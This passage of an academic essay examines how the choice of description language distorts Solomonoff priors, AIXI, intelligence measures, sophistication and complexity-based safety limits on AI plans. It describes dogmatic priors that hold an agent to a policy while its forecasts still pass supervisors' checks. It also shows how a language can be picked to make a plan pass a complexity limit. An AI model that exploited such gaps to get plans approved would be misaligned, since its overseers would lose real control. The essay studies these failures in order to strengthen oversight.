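If the agent waters at dawn, it will never receive another reward if ν is right, and it can receive at most 1 if ξ is right. The expected reward is therefore at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. Watering at noon is worth about 0.3 under either hypothesis, so the agent waters at noon.

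In general, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, π's next action is the only optimal one. A dogmatic agent will keep to a policy that predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, even though that policy earns 1/3, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is always an ε small enough to keep it following π until the end.

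The agent could refute ν only by departing from π, but ν makes any departure look ruinous. On every history that the agent actually encounters, ξ′ makes the same predictions as ξ, so supervisors who checked the agent's forecasts against events would find nothing wrong with them.

### How small a change is enough

The original prior keeps a weight of ε/2 in the mixture. For ε = 0.01 that is 1/200, or about 7.6 extra bits of description.

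| ε (the agent keeps to π while it expects more than this) | Weight of the original prior | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 11.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | 20.9 |

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a variant in which the original prior keeps a weight of ε, which saves one bit. In the other direction, an interpreter that runs on the ordinary machine and simulates the dogmatic one must contain descriptions of π, ε and the ordinary machine itself. The interpreter could be long if π is an elaborate policy, but "do nothing" takes only a few bits to describe.

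A change of 7.6 bits would raise a predictor's guaranteed limit on mistakes by fewer than eight over an infinite sequence. The same change can determine everything an agent does, so a small translation constant does not guarantee safe behaviour. The constants of 400 and 600 bits between the human language H and the AI's language M seemed optimistic, yet they are easily large enough to allow a dogma. A designer could exploit this by choosing a language that holds an agent to a policy she considers safe, but any safety would then come from her choice of policy and not from simplicity.

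Leike also describes a change of language that leaves every description length unchanged but still disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs for which it has found a proof, in a fixed formal system, that they never overestimate the reward they can obtain. It follows whichever of these programs gives the highest estimate.

Leike alters the universal machine so that it first spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it finds one, it reports a value of 2, even though the maximum is 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the altered machine prints exactly what the original prints. But Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that a 2 will never appear. As a result, no program passes the agent's test, and the agent has no program to follow.

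### Measures of intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed defining an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score is the average value of the agent's policy over all environments, weighted by a simplicity prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents this score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. AIXI gets the highest possible score, provided that AIXI and the score use the same universal machine.

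Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score badly when its prior differs from the one used to score it. A dogmatic prior for a bad enough policy can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing the scoring prior instead can have a similar effect. If that prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal prior under which it scores almost as high as any policy can.

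One way to avoid the weights is to ask only for Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal on any machine, but so is every other policy. If a rival does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions at some point. We can then construct an environment with the same history up to that point, which afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π does and 0 forever if it doesn't. π does better than the rival there. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

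### Does the prior favour simplicity at all?

*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) casts doubt even on the claim that each of these priors favours simplicity in some language, however odd.

In Solomonoff's definition, fair coin flips supply the digits of a program, so a program p has a weight of 2^−|p|. Sterkenburg replaces the fair coin with other random processes. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten ones has a probability of 0.35 and a program of three zeros has a probability of 0.001, so the longer program has about 350 times the weight of the shorter one.

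Sterkenburg proves that the biased coin nevertheless yields exactly the same class of priors. If a universal machine produces some prior from fair tosses, another universal machine produces that very prior from the biased ones, and the reverse is also true. The same goes for any computable random process that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. (For some processes, he has to exclude machines that need a header which the process never produces.)

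Solomonoff justified his prior by Occam's razor, since it gives short programs more weight than long ones, and by the principle of indifference, since it gives programs of equal length equal weight. But both features come from the fair coin, which the definition does not need. Sterkenburg concludes that his result undermines both justifications, insofar as they depend on the fair coin. He also rebuts Hutter's argument that weights of 2^−K are optimal because no other computable choice of weights can exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg shows that every universal prior of this kind can be written with weights that have this property.

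The result holds for the class of priors as a whole, but on any one machine the choice of coin still affects the prior. A designer who has chosen a language can truthfully say that her prior favours what is short in that language. But she needs a reason other than shortness to trust the language.

### Are the bad priors too contrived to matter?

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their constructions are unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen, and Markus Müller's attempt to single out natural machines failed. The requirement would also be too lax, because a length limit high enough to allow real interpreters would also allow dogmatic machines for every policy with a description of moderate length.

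Averaging over all languages does not avoid the problem either, because one must then choose the weights instead of a single language. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that weighted averages over all universal machines form the same class of priors as single machines do.

A defender can plausibly reply that nobody would arrive at a dogmatic language by accident. C, for example, was not designed with a threat of eternal punishment built in. But an agent can stop exploring too early without such a threat, as the one with two buttons does. Leike cites a theorem by Laurent Orseau that, for every universal prior, there is some computable environment in which AIXI settles for a good enough strategy and never learns to do better. With an ordinary language the damage may be small, but the language still influences which possibilities the agent leaves untested.

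### What exploration repairs and what it costs

The more constructive reply is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. The greenhouse agent would draw from ξ instead of ν in about one draw in a hundred. Eventually such a draw would lead it to water at dawn, and a single positive reward after that would permanently refute ν.

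Leike proves that the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever positive weights the agent starts with. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. If its planning horizon is bounded, Inq's gap shrinks to zero with probability 1, which is a stronger guarantee. Leike and Hutter had listed this as impossible, but the proof they relied on covers only agents that never act at random.

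These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, which may already be bad. Once the agent has fallen into a trap it cannot escape, all actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal whatever it does.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with Inq's guarantee must also keep taking risks. Suppose it tried some course of action only finitely often. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent has to keep trying. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is at most about 1 in 23,000, and it falls towards zero with further attempts. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated,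 meaning that it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, but every agent of this kind that they knew of ends up destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, exploration is much less risky. Leike shows that, under mild conditions on how the agent discounts the future, its average loss per step compared with the best policy then goes to zero. In such a world, a poor choice of language does only temporary harm. Where mistakes are irreversible, the agent either relies on its prior about the actions it hasn't tried or risks permanent harm by trying them.

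Cohen and colleagues propose a third option, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. When Mentee expects to learn a lot from watching, it lets the mentor choose the action. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. The mentor need not be an expert, but must be someone who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger. When Mentee is in control, it can still take such a sequence if its prior makes the sequence look attractive.

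## The view that a suitable language can be singled out

A bad description language can ruin an agent, but a designer may still hope to find a good one. According to the overview *Solomonoff induction* (2026), many people still regard the choice of universal machine as a main challenge for the theory. Those who think they can meet it have tried to justify a particular choice by appealing to the mathematics of computation, the structure of the world, the people a safety criterion should protect, or the agent's own body.

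### Stricter definitions

The most modest mathematical approach keeps the definition of description length but sets stricter requirements for the machine. Kolmogorov required only that the machine be optimal, meaning that its shortest descriptions are at most a constant longer than any other machine's. Solomonoff required that it run any other machine's program unchanged once a fixed header is added to the front of the program. An optimal machine that accepts only programs with an even number of digits, for example, fails Solomonoff's requirement.

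*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) proves that the stricter requirement doesn't rule out any optimal machine's way of assigning lengths to objects. Suppose D is an optimal machine. If d is large enough, a string that begins with d zeros can't be D's shortest program for anything, because the string itself has a shorter description: stating d takes only about 2 log d bits, and the rest of the string can follow unchanged. We can therefore alter D so that, after reading d zeros, it runs the rest of its input on a universal machine. The altered machine passes Solomonoff's test, and if d is large enough, every object keeps exactly the length it had on D.

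The strict definition still allows universal machines on which every string has an even complexity, and others on which every string has an odd complexity.

### Machines that imitate one another

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to rank the machines. He compares an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, with U_bad, which is built like the earlier machine that prints a library from two bits. U_bad prints a string s of a million random digits when its input is 0. When its input starts with 1, it runs the rest on U_nice. U_bad needs one extra digit to imitate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad. This suggests that unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard to imitate.

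Müller turns this into a ranking by defining a random walk among universal machines. After reading one binary digit, a universal machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, usually a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If both digits lead to universal machines, a coin toss decides between them, and if only one does, the walk goes there. The walk moves from U_bad to U_nice immediately but hardly ever reaches U_bad from U_nice. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, these shares (a stationary distribution) would rank the machines by naturalness. Averaging over all the machines, using these shares as weights, would then give every string a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

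No such distribution exists. Müller constructs an infinite sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which the i-th machine reads i digits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. Every machine in the sequence is universal because it can turn into an ordinary universal machine, but the chance of this is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃. The chance shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has about a 29 per cent chance of staying in the sequence forever. The long-run share of every machine is therefore zero. Müller likens M₁ to a computer virus, because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

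The walk does settle on some smaller sets of machines. In one example, every machine in the set restarts as one chosen machine whenever a certain string of digits appears in the input. If that string is two digits long, the chosen machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight, so the ranking depends a good deal on which machine was chosen.

Another argument from the same paper applies to more than random walks. We can relabel the outputs of any family of machines, for instance by making each machine print s wherever it would have printed a single 0, and vice versa. Every interpreter within the family still works, so the translation constants don't change. But s now has a description of a few bits, and the digit 0 needs about a million. A rule based only on how easily machines imitate one another therefore can't distinguish the relabelled family from the original.

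Müller gives this a physical meaning. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, someone has to write down the state of its particles, for example by listing either the positions or the velocities first. Switching between these formats is a relabelling. He concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants that depend on the choice of language must fail.

That seems right if the aim is to remove the constants completely. But putting velocities before positions changes description lengths by at most the few bits needed to state the swap, while the swap that favours s takes about a million bits to state. Someone who only wants to exclude extravagant machines could still do that if she had an independent standard of extravagance.

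The usual candidate is a reference machine, such as a small Turing machine, but Leike objected that a defender of this view has to choose that machine too. If she justifies it by its short interpreters on a third machine, she then has to justify the third. She could instead point to a group of familiar languages with short interpreters for one another, but relabelled versions of those languages have equally short interpreters for one another. Averaging doesn't end the regress either. Young concludes from the result on averages that any class of machines with better properties would have to exclude arbitrary weightings of other machines. The defender eventually has to appeal to something other than the lengths of interpreters.

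### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis appealed to the world to single out a language. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with strength, where a stronger theory rules out more. "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) shows how the choice of predicates can undermine this account. For any long, detailed theory T, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where T is true and to nothing in other worlds. The theory "everything is F" is then as strong as T but only three words long, much as U_bad gives s a short description. If such predicates are allowed, the strongest true theory is also among the simplest, and every regularity becomes a law.

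Lewis's remedy was to restrict the vocabulary. He thought that a small number of properties are perfectly natural, meaning that things that share them are genuinely alike and that together they are enough to describe the world completely. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples. Theories must be stated in terms of these properties before their simplicity is compared, which excludes F. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how long a chain of definitions connects them to the perfectly natural ones. Grue is less natural than green because its chain is longer, though the chain for green is already long.

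If Lewis is right, there is a fact about which words are basic, and a designer can be mistaken about it. That fact is hard to discover because we learn which properties are natural from our best theories, and we chose those theories partly because they were simple in the vocabulary we already had. Bas van Fraassen objected that a science could therefore meet all its own standards and still use the wrong predicates, without anyone being able to tell.

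Even the right list would be of little use to the designer of a safety criterion. In a language of masses and charges, "the patient has agreed to the operation" would be extremely long, and a uniform cloud of hydrogen would be far simpler to describe than a working hospital. The list also does not specify how many bits each word should take.

Later versions of Lewis's account give up the single vocabulary. Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed in 2009 that laws are relative to a choice of basic kinds, so that physics and ecology each have a best theory in their own terms. Barry Loewer suggested judging a theory and its vocabulary together, by the standards scientists have developed. A defender of a relativised account can't reject F as illegitimate in itself, only as useless for anything scientists want to do, which is a more practical reason than Lewis wanted.

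The forum post *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* tentatively makes a similar suggestion for Solomonoff's prior, which is to use a language that makes it easy to specify a hypothesis by its ontology (the things that exist according to the hypothesis). The post acknowledges that nobody has formalised this.

### The language of the people a criterion protects

For a safety criterion, the practical reason for choosing a language may be the better one. If people limit the complexity of an AI's plans so that they can foresee what they are approving, they need to measure length in a language they can follow, and a Turing machine's small size does not make its language easy to follow.

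Using this idea requires writing the human language down, which Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) did for binary strings in *LT²C²*. Their programming language uses operations that people plausibly carry out in their heads, such as printing a digit and repeating a pattern. It can produce any finite string, but they deliberately made it too weak to exploit patterns that people can't see, such as the one behind the first 40 binary digits of π after the point, which look random to almost everyone. Because the language is so weak, description length in it can be computed in polynomial time, so it is possible to prove that a string is complex as well as that it is simple.

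Romano and colleagues tested the language on strings that people produced while trying to be random. The participants understood randomness well and avoided the usual mistake of switching between 0 and 1 too often, so any remaining patterns might show how they think. Their strings were simpler in the language than those of a pseudorandom number generator, and became simpler as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. When the researchers fitted the language to part of one participant's output, it predicted the rest better than an average fit did.

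This evidence comes from strings that people produced, not from their judgements about which strings are complex. On such judgements, the paper cites earlier work by Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold, who found that a simple measure inspired by description length correlates well with how random a string looks to people. All of this work concerns strings of zeros and ones, and it is far from identifying a suitable language for describing hospitals. The individual fits also suggest that people differ, in which case there may be no single human language on which to base a criterion.

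In the earlier example, both the human language H and the AI's language M were universal, with interpreters of 400 and 600 bits. If H is as weak as the language of Romano and colleagues, M can still interpret H, but no program in H, however long, can interpret M. A million digits of π might take a few hundred bits in M and close to a million in H, and the gap grows with the number of digits. Lowering the AI's limit by 400 bits then no longer protects anyone, and the AI would have to submit its plans in H itself.

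How weak H is depends on what tools the supervisors have. Romano and colleagues considered only supervisors thinking without paper or computers. A supervisor with a laptop can run any program, which makes her language universal again, but she may not understand the program she runs.

### The agent's body and Bennett's weakness

Michael Timothy Bennett attributes the problem to treating an agent as software. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) represents AIXI's situation as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the mind, f₂ the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails. How f₁ performs depends on f₂, so no result about f₁ alone can be objective. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023), he compares treating an agent as software to Descartes's separation of mind and body. He would treat the agent as part of the world,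 which leaves the universe as the only interpreter.

Bennett also replaces description length with *weakness*. A *word* (his term is "declarative program") is the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. A *vocabulary* is a finite set of words, which represent the distinctions that a particular body can make. A *statement* is a set of words that can all be true together. The *extension* of a statement is the set of all statements that contain it, including itself, so it covers every way of adding detail without contradiction. The weakness of a statement is the number of statements in its extension.

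*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, whereas others would choose the shortest. In one example, two hypotheses fit the same training cases. One is a single word compatible with two of the six possible cases, and the other has two words and is compatible with four. Choosing by description length would select the first, but Bennett would select the second because it is weaker, meaning that it is compatible with more cases.

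His proof that weakness is the better guide assumes that every task one can state in the vocabulary is equally likely. A learner who has seen part of a task needs a hypothesis that will also be right about the rest. If the hypothesis allows n statements outside the part already seen, it fits 2^n of the possible continuations, so each additional statement doubles its chance of being right.

Bennett tested this on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem consisted of 16 eight-digit strings, with four digits for the input and four for the output, and the program had to fill in one missing digit. It received some of the strings and computed both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. A hypothesis counted as successful if it reproduced all 16 strings. Each setting had between 75 and 256 trials.

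| Operation | Strings seen | Weakest hypothesis succeeds | Shortest hypothesis succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often. The smallest ratio is well within the margin of error, and the largest compares success rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent, but the advantage with 14 strings is clear. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) calls this a 110–500 per cent improvement, but the correct range is 10–400 per cent. The experiment used only one vocabulary, logical expressions about eight digits, so it couldn't show what happens when the vocabulary changes.

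A small example shows that the vocabulary matters. Suppose a robot has the words *on* and *off* for a lamp and *open* and *shut* for a door. The statement "on" has a weakness of 3, because the robot can leave it alone, add "open" or add "shut". "Open" also has a weakness of 3. Now suppose the robot gains one more word, either *ajar*, which is true in some of the states where the door is open, or *dim*, which is true in some of the states where the lamp is on.

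| Vocabulary | Weakness of "on" | Weakness of "open" |
|---|---|---|
| on, off, open, shut | 3 | 3 |
| the same, plus *ajar* | 5 | 6 |
| the same, plus *dim* | 6 | 5 |

Both statements always have a description length of one word, but which one is weaker depends on whether the robot has finer words for doors or for lamps. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely also changes with the vocabulary, because the vocabulary determines which tasks are counted.

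Bennett's *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* states that weakness is optimal for a fixed vocabulary, and compares vocabularies by how weak a correct policy they allow. The best by that measure is the unrestricted vocabulary, which has a word for every set of states, but no finite body could implement it. Bennett adds that this vocabulary can describe any behaviour in one word, so all behaviours are equally simple in it.

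Short hypotheses nevertheless do well in practice, which Bennett attributes to two pressures. Engineers design languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours adaptable organisms. He argues that both lead to vocabularies in which weak, widely applicable statements take short forms. If he is right, people have some reason to trust a language that has served them for a long time, though only for the kinds of task that shaped it.

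Bennett's recent work still depends on a vocabulary. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) renames weakness "freedom" and applies it to generative models, which produce text or images. A prompt for which the model can give *a* different outputs contributes a factor of 2^*a* − 1, so three possible outputs contribute 7 and two contribute 3. Selecting among trained models by freedom beat selecting by validation in 29 of 30 cases, which is good evidence that the quantity is useful. But someone still has to decide whether two nearly identical images count as one output or two, and Bennett defines freedom relative to "the chosen embodied language".

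His best reply is that a body's vocabulary is a physical fact about its sensors and circuits, so the person doing the calculation doesn't choose it. This is fair for a robot that already exists, although the same computer can be described in machine instructions or in the terms of a numerical library, which give different vocabularies. But the AI's body is the wrong one to use for safety, because a criterion based on the AI's own distinctions measures how simple plans are in M, and the supervisors need to know how simple they are in H.

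### Relative and arbitrary

None of these attempts finds a language that is right for every purpose, but a safety criterion has only one purpose. A result is *relative* to a choice if a different choice would have changed it, but the choice is *arbitrary* only if whoever made it had no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. For example, speed is relative to a frame of reference, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour along a road may be moving at over 1,000 around the Earth's axis. Speed limits use the road as the frame because that is where the pedestrians are, so the choice of frame is not arbitrary.

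Agreement can be a reason to use a particular language, as it is for driving on the left. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests agreeing on a universal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people converge on because it stands out. People can still use their preferred language, but they include an interpreter for it, written for the common machine, in their background information, which the paper's bounds explicitly take into account. This makes different people's figures comparable, but it gives no reason to think that a plan with a low figure is safe.

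A reason for choosing a language is more useful if it can turn out to be false, as "the staff can follow descriptions in this language" can. If nurses regularly misread short descriptions of what a hospital's AI is about to do, the designer has chosen a bad language by her own standard. She should give her reason before she sees which plans the language favours, because otherwise she could pick a language to justify almost any plan.

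Reasons like this will usually leave several candidate languages. One can then accept only the verdicts they all share. *Realism about the external world* applies an extreme version of this to prediction and counts as the theory's predictions only those that hold for every universal machine. For example, on every machine, the probability that the next digit is a 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer. But no length of run is enough to make that probability 99 per cent on every machine, because for any given length some machine assigns a higher probability to a 0. Rankings are affected even more, since for any two plans of different complexity, some machine reverses their order.

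If only a handful of languages are allowed, many more comparisons of simplicity hold in all of them. Suppose that for every pair of these languages, the two translation constants add up to at most 1,000 bits. Then a plan that is more than 1,000 bits simpler than another in one language is simpler in all of them. A complexity limit can also cover all the languages if the AI has to submit a short enough program in each. This blocks more plans than a limit in one language would, but an oddity in one language can't get a plan approved on its own.

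## The view that structure can be measured apart from incidental detail

Pouring a cup of tea moves the air in the room. A complete description of the effects would include the new positions of countless molecules, so a limit on description length would forbid pouring it. People care about only a small part of that description, such as the cup now being full and hot. A criterion that counted only this part would be far more usable, and it might also avoid the problem of choosing a language. Proponents hope that an object's regularities are a fact about the object, so that any reasonable language would separate them from incidental detail in the same way.

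### Two-part descriptions

In 1974, Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate a string's structure from its incidental detail. He left only a short abstract about it, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi quote and develop into a theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. A two-part description of a string x consists of a model, which captures the regularities, and the remaining detail that picks out x given the model. In Kolmogorov's version, the model is a finite set S of strings that includes x. Its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and stops. Given this list, specifying the position of x takes log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. The total, K(S) + log₂ |S|, can't be lower than K(x) by more than a small constant, because the two parts together are enough to print x.

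Suppose x records 1,000 tosses of a coin that landed heads 700 times, in no particular order. There are about 2^876 sequences with 700 heads, so it takes about 876 bits to pick out x from them. A program that lists these sequences needs little more than the numbers 1,000 and 700. Assume this program takes 60 bits, and a program that lists all sequences of 1,000 tosses takes 40.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out x | Total |
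|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of 1,000 tosses | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Those with 700 heads | 60 | 876 | 936 |
| Those that also start with the same 100 tosses as x | 148 | 788 | 936 |
| x alone | 936 | 0 | 936 |

Including the number of heads adds 20 bits to the model and removes 124 bits from the detail. Including the first 100 tosses as well leaves the total length unchanged, because it only moves 88 bits from the detail to the model. The 60-bit model therefore seems to contain all the structure in x, and K(x) is about 936.

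Kolmogorov's structure function shows how much detail remains when the model may take at most α bits:

h_x(α) = min { log |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }

In the example, h_x is 1,000 at α = 40 and 876 at α = 60. It then falls by one bit for every bit added to the model, reaching 0 at α = 936. Kolmogorov took this early drop and steady slope as the sign of an object that is random in a positive sense, meaning that it is a typical product of a simple random process. Other objects are random only in the negative sense that they have no short description.

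Vereshchagin and Vitányi study two companion curves. One gives the shortest two-part code, the lowest total K(S) + log |S| that a model of at most α bits can achieve. The other gives the lowest *randomness deficiency*, which measures how untypical x is of a model:

δ(x | S) = log |S| − K(x | S)

Here K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given S as input. If x is typical of S, no program can identify it in fewer bits than its position on the list takes, and the deficiency is close to zero. Our x isn't typical of the set of all sequences of 1,000 tosses. A program can specify that x has 700 heads in 20 bits and give its position among the sequences with 700 heads in another 876, so the deficiency is 1,000 − 896 = 104 bits.

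The first model's total is also 104 bits above K(x), and this is no coincidence. Describing S and then x given S is one way to describe x, so K(x) is at most K(S) + K(x | S), up to a small constant. A model's deficiency is therefore at most the amount by which its total exceeds K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the lowest deficiency at each level of complexity matches the lowest excess, up to logarithmic terms. The shortest two-part code therefore gives a model that fits as well as any model of that complexity can. This holds with certainty, not just with high probability, even if the process that produced the data isn't among the models.

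Sophistication reduces the curve to a single number, the complexity of the simplest model whose total is within a tolerance c of the best possible:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c }

The sequence of tosses has a sophistication of 60 at a tolerance of 10 bits. If the tolerance is raised to 104 bits, the first model also qualifies, and the sophistication drops to 40.

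Moshe Koppel, who coined the term in the 1980s, used a program that halts on every input as the model, instead of a set. The detail is the input that makes the program print x. The model can also be a probability distribution. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time gives x a probability of about 2^−881, so the detail takes 881 bits. The set took 876 bits because it fixes the exact number of heads. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* shows that sets, distributions and halting programs give equivalent results, again with at most logarithmic differences. These logarithmic terms can be as large as the 60-bit model in our example, so the theorems are informative only for much longer strings.

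Vitányi's result covers different kinds of model within one language. The structure function as a whole also changes fairly little when the language changes. With the interpreters of 400 and 600 bits from the earlier example, a set that takes α bits to describe in the AI's language M takes at most α + 400 in the human language H. So h_H(α + 400) is at most h_M(α), and likewise h_M(α + 600) is at most h_H(α). Changing the language therefore shifts the curve sideways by at most 600 bits. A problem arises when someone reads a single number off the curve and treats it as the amount of structure.

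### Models that imitate all other models

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two problems for sophistication*, list conditions that a measure of structure should meet. It should count the bits that describe an object's structure, and changing the language should change it by only a limited amount. It should also be able to grow without limit, and it shouldn't always be within a constant of K(x), because then it would provide no information beyond K(x). They argue that no published definition has been shown to meet all of these conditions, and that most of the definitions certainly fail at least one.

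If any program can serve as a model, an interpreter can serve as the model for x, with the shortest program for x as the detail. The total description length is then K(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Once the tolerance for exceeding K(x) is at least the interpreter's length, every object has this same short model, and everything specific to a novel or a symphony counts as detail.

Koppel's requirement that the model halt on every input excludes ordinary interpreters, because some of the programs they run never halt. Bloem and colleagues get around this with a timer. Their interpreter allows a program of n bits A(n) steps, where A is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, and prints 0 if the program hasn't finished by then. A(4) already has far too many digits for anyone to write down, so the timer makes no difference to any program that people could run to completion. They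 prove that for every tolerance there is a language in which all objects that such programs can produce have a sophistication below some fixed bound. In that language, the collected works of Shakespeare would count as noise even if they were built into the machine that generated the data.

Other languages make too much of an object count as structure. Suppose a language adds 100 bits to every model except those that contain a single string. In the coin example, the model with 700 heads now takes 160 bits, for a total of 1,036, while the total for x alone stays at about 936. With a tolerance of 50 bits, only x alone qualifies, so the sophistication rises from 60 to 936. Bloem and colleagues prove that such languages exist for Kolmogorov's finite sets and for several later definitions. A designer can therefore choose a language that makes nearly everything about an object count as structure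 or, if interpreters are among the models, nearly nothing.

Some definitions depend even more on the choice of universal machine, because they take a model's length from that machine's own numbering of machines. In the slides of *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem and colleagues describe a universal machine that runs machine number i only after reading 2^i zeros. A machine that would normally take 400 bits to describe then needs more zeros than the observable universe could store. K(x) hardly changes, because a program can switch to a more efficient interpreter. Measuring a model by the length of its shortest description, as K(S) does, fixes this problem but doesn't prevent the other two failures.

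### Jumps and coarse sophistication

Both of those failures occur because the cut-off at c is sharp. A model whose total is exactly c bits above K(x) can determine the sophistication, but a model whose total is one bit longer is ignored.

Suppose some data come from the machine with Shakespeare built in. The model that describes this machine takes ten million bits and gives a total description length of K(x). A timed interpreter takes 400 bits in H, so its total is K(x) + 400. The sophistication of the data could be as high as ten million bits with a tolerance of 399 bits, but it is at most 400 bits with a tolerance of 400.

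A change of language can have the same effect. If the tolerance is 500 bits, the interpreter qualifies in H, but the shortest timed interpreter in M might take 600 bits and fail to qualify. The sophistication could then jump to ten million, although K(x) differs by at most 600 bits between the two languages. Bloem and colleagues can't prove that such jumps are always possible, but they see no reason to doubt it. They cite *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) for the result that even logarithmic changes in the tolerance can cause them, and logarithms are small (the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20).

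*Coarse sophistication* avoids the cut-off by adding the tolerance to the score and choosing whichever tolerance gives the lowest sum. The smallest tolerance that admits a model S is K(S) + log |S| − K(x), so we can write coarse sophistication as

min over S of { 2K(S) + log |S| } − K(x)

Coarse sophistication is stable because it has no cut-off that a model could fail to meet. Switching from H to M can raise K(S), which is counted twice, by at most 600 bits and lower K(x) by at most 400, so coarse sophistication rises by at most 1,600 bits.

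Coarse sophistication can miss structure because it counts every bit of the model twice. Suppose a coin lands heads 140 times in 200 tosses. The model containing all sequences again takes 40 bits, and the model containing only those with 140 heads takes 60. Picking out the actual sequence takes another 200 bits with the first model and 172 with the second, for totals of 240 and 232. The second model gives the shorter description, but its 20 extra bits save only 28 bits of detail, and coarse sophistication requires them to save more than 40. It therefore selects the first model, which leaves out the coin's bias.

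A more serious limitation is that coarse sophistication is tiny for every object anyone is likely to encounter. In the Shakespeare example, the timed interpreter gives a score of 400 + 400 = 800, and it would give the same score for any other data that a program can produce before the timer runs out. Bloem and colleagues prove that this holds in every language if the models are halting programs, although the bound depends on the language. If the models are finite sets, the score is at most about twice the number of bits needed to describe K(x), plus a constant. For an object of a million bits, that is about 60 bits plus the constant. Coarse sophistication is stable across languages, but for such objects the score is so small that it has little room to change.

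### What large models contain

Vitányi proves that some highly sophisticated strings consist entirely of structure, in the sense that the simplest good model of the string is the string itself. But this isn't what people usually mean by "structure".

A construction that Péter Gács, John Tromp and Vitányi published in 2001 shows where it comes from. In a slightly simplified version, we take a shortest program for x, which has k bits. We run all programs of at most k bits side by side and list each one when it halts. Suppose 13 eventually halt. In binary, 13 is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1, so we divide the list into blocks of eight, four and one. The model for x is the set of outputs from the block that contains x's program.

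| Position of x's program | Digits of 1101 that the model needs | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
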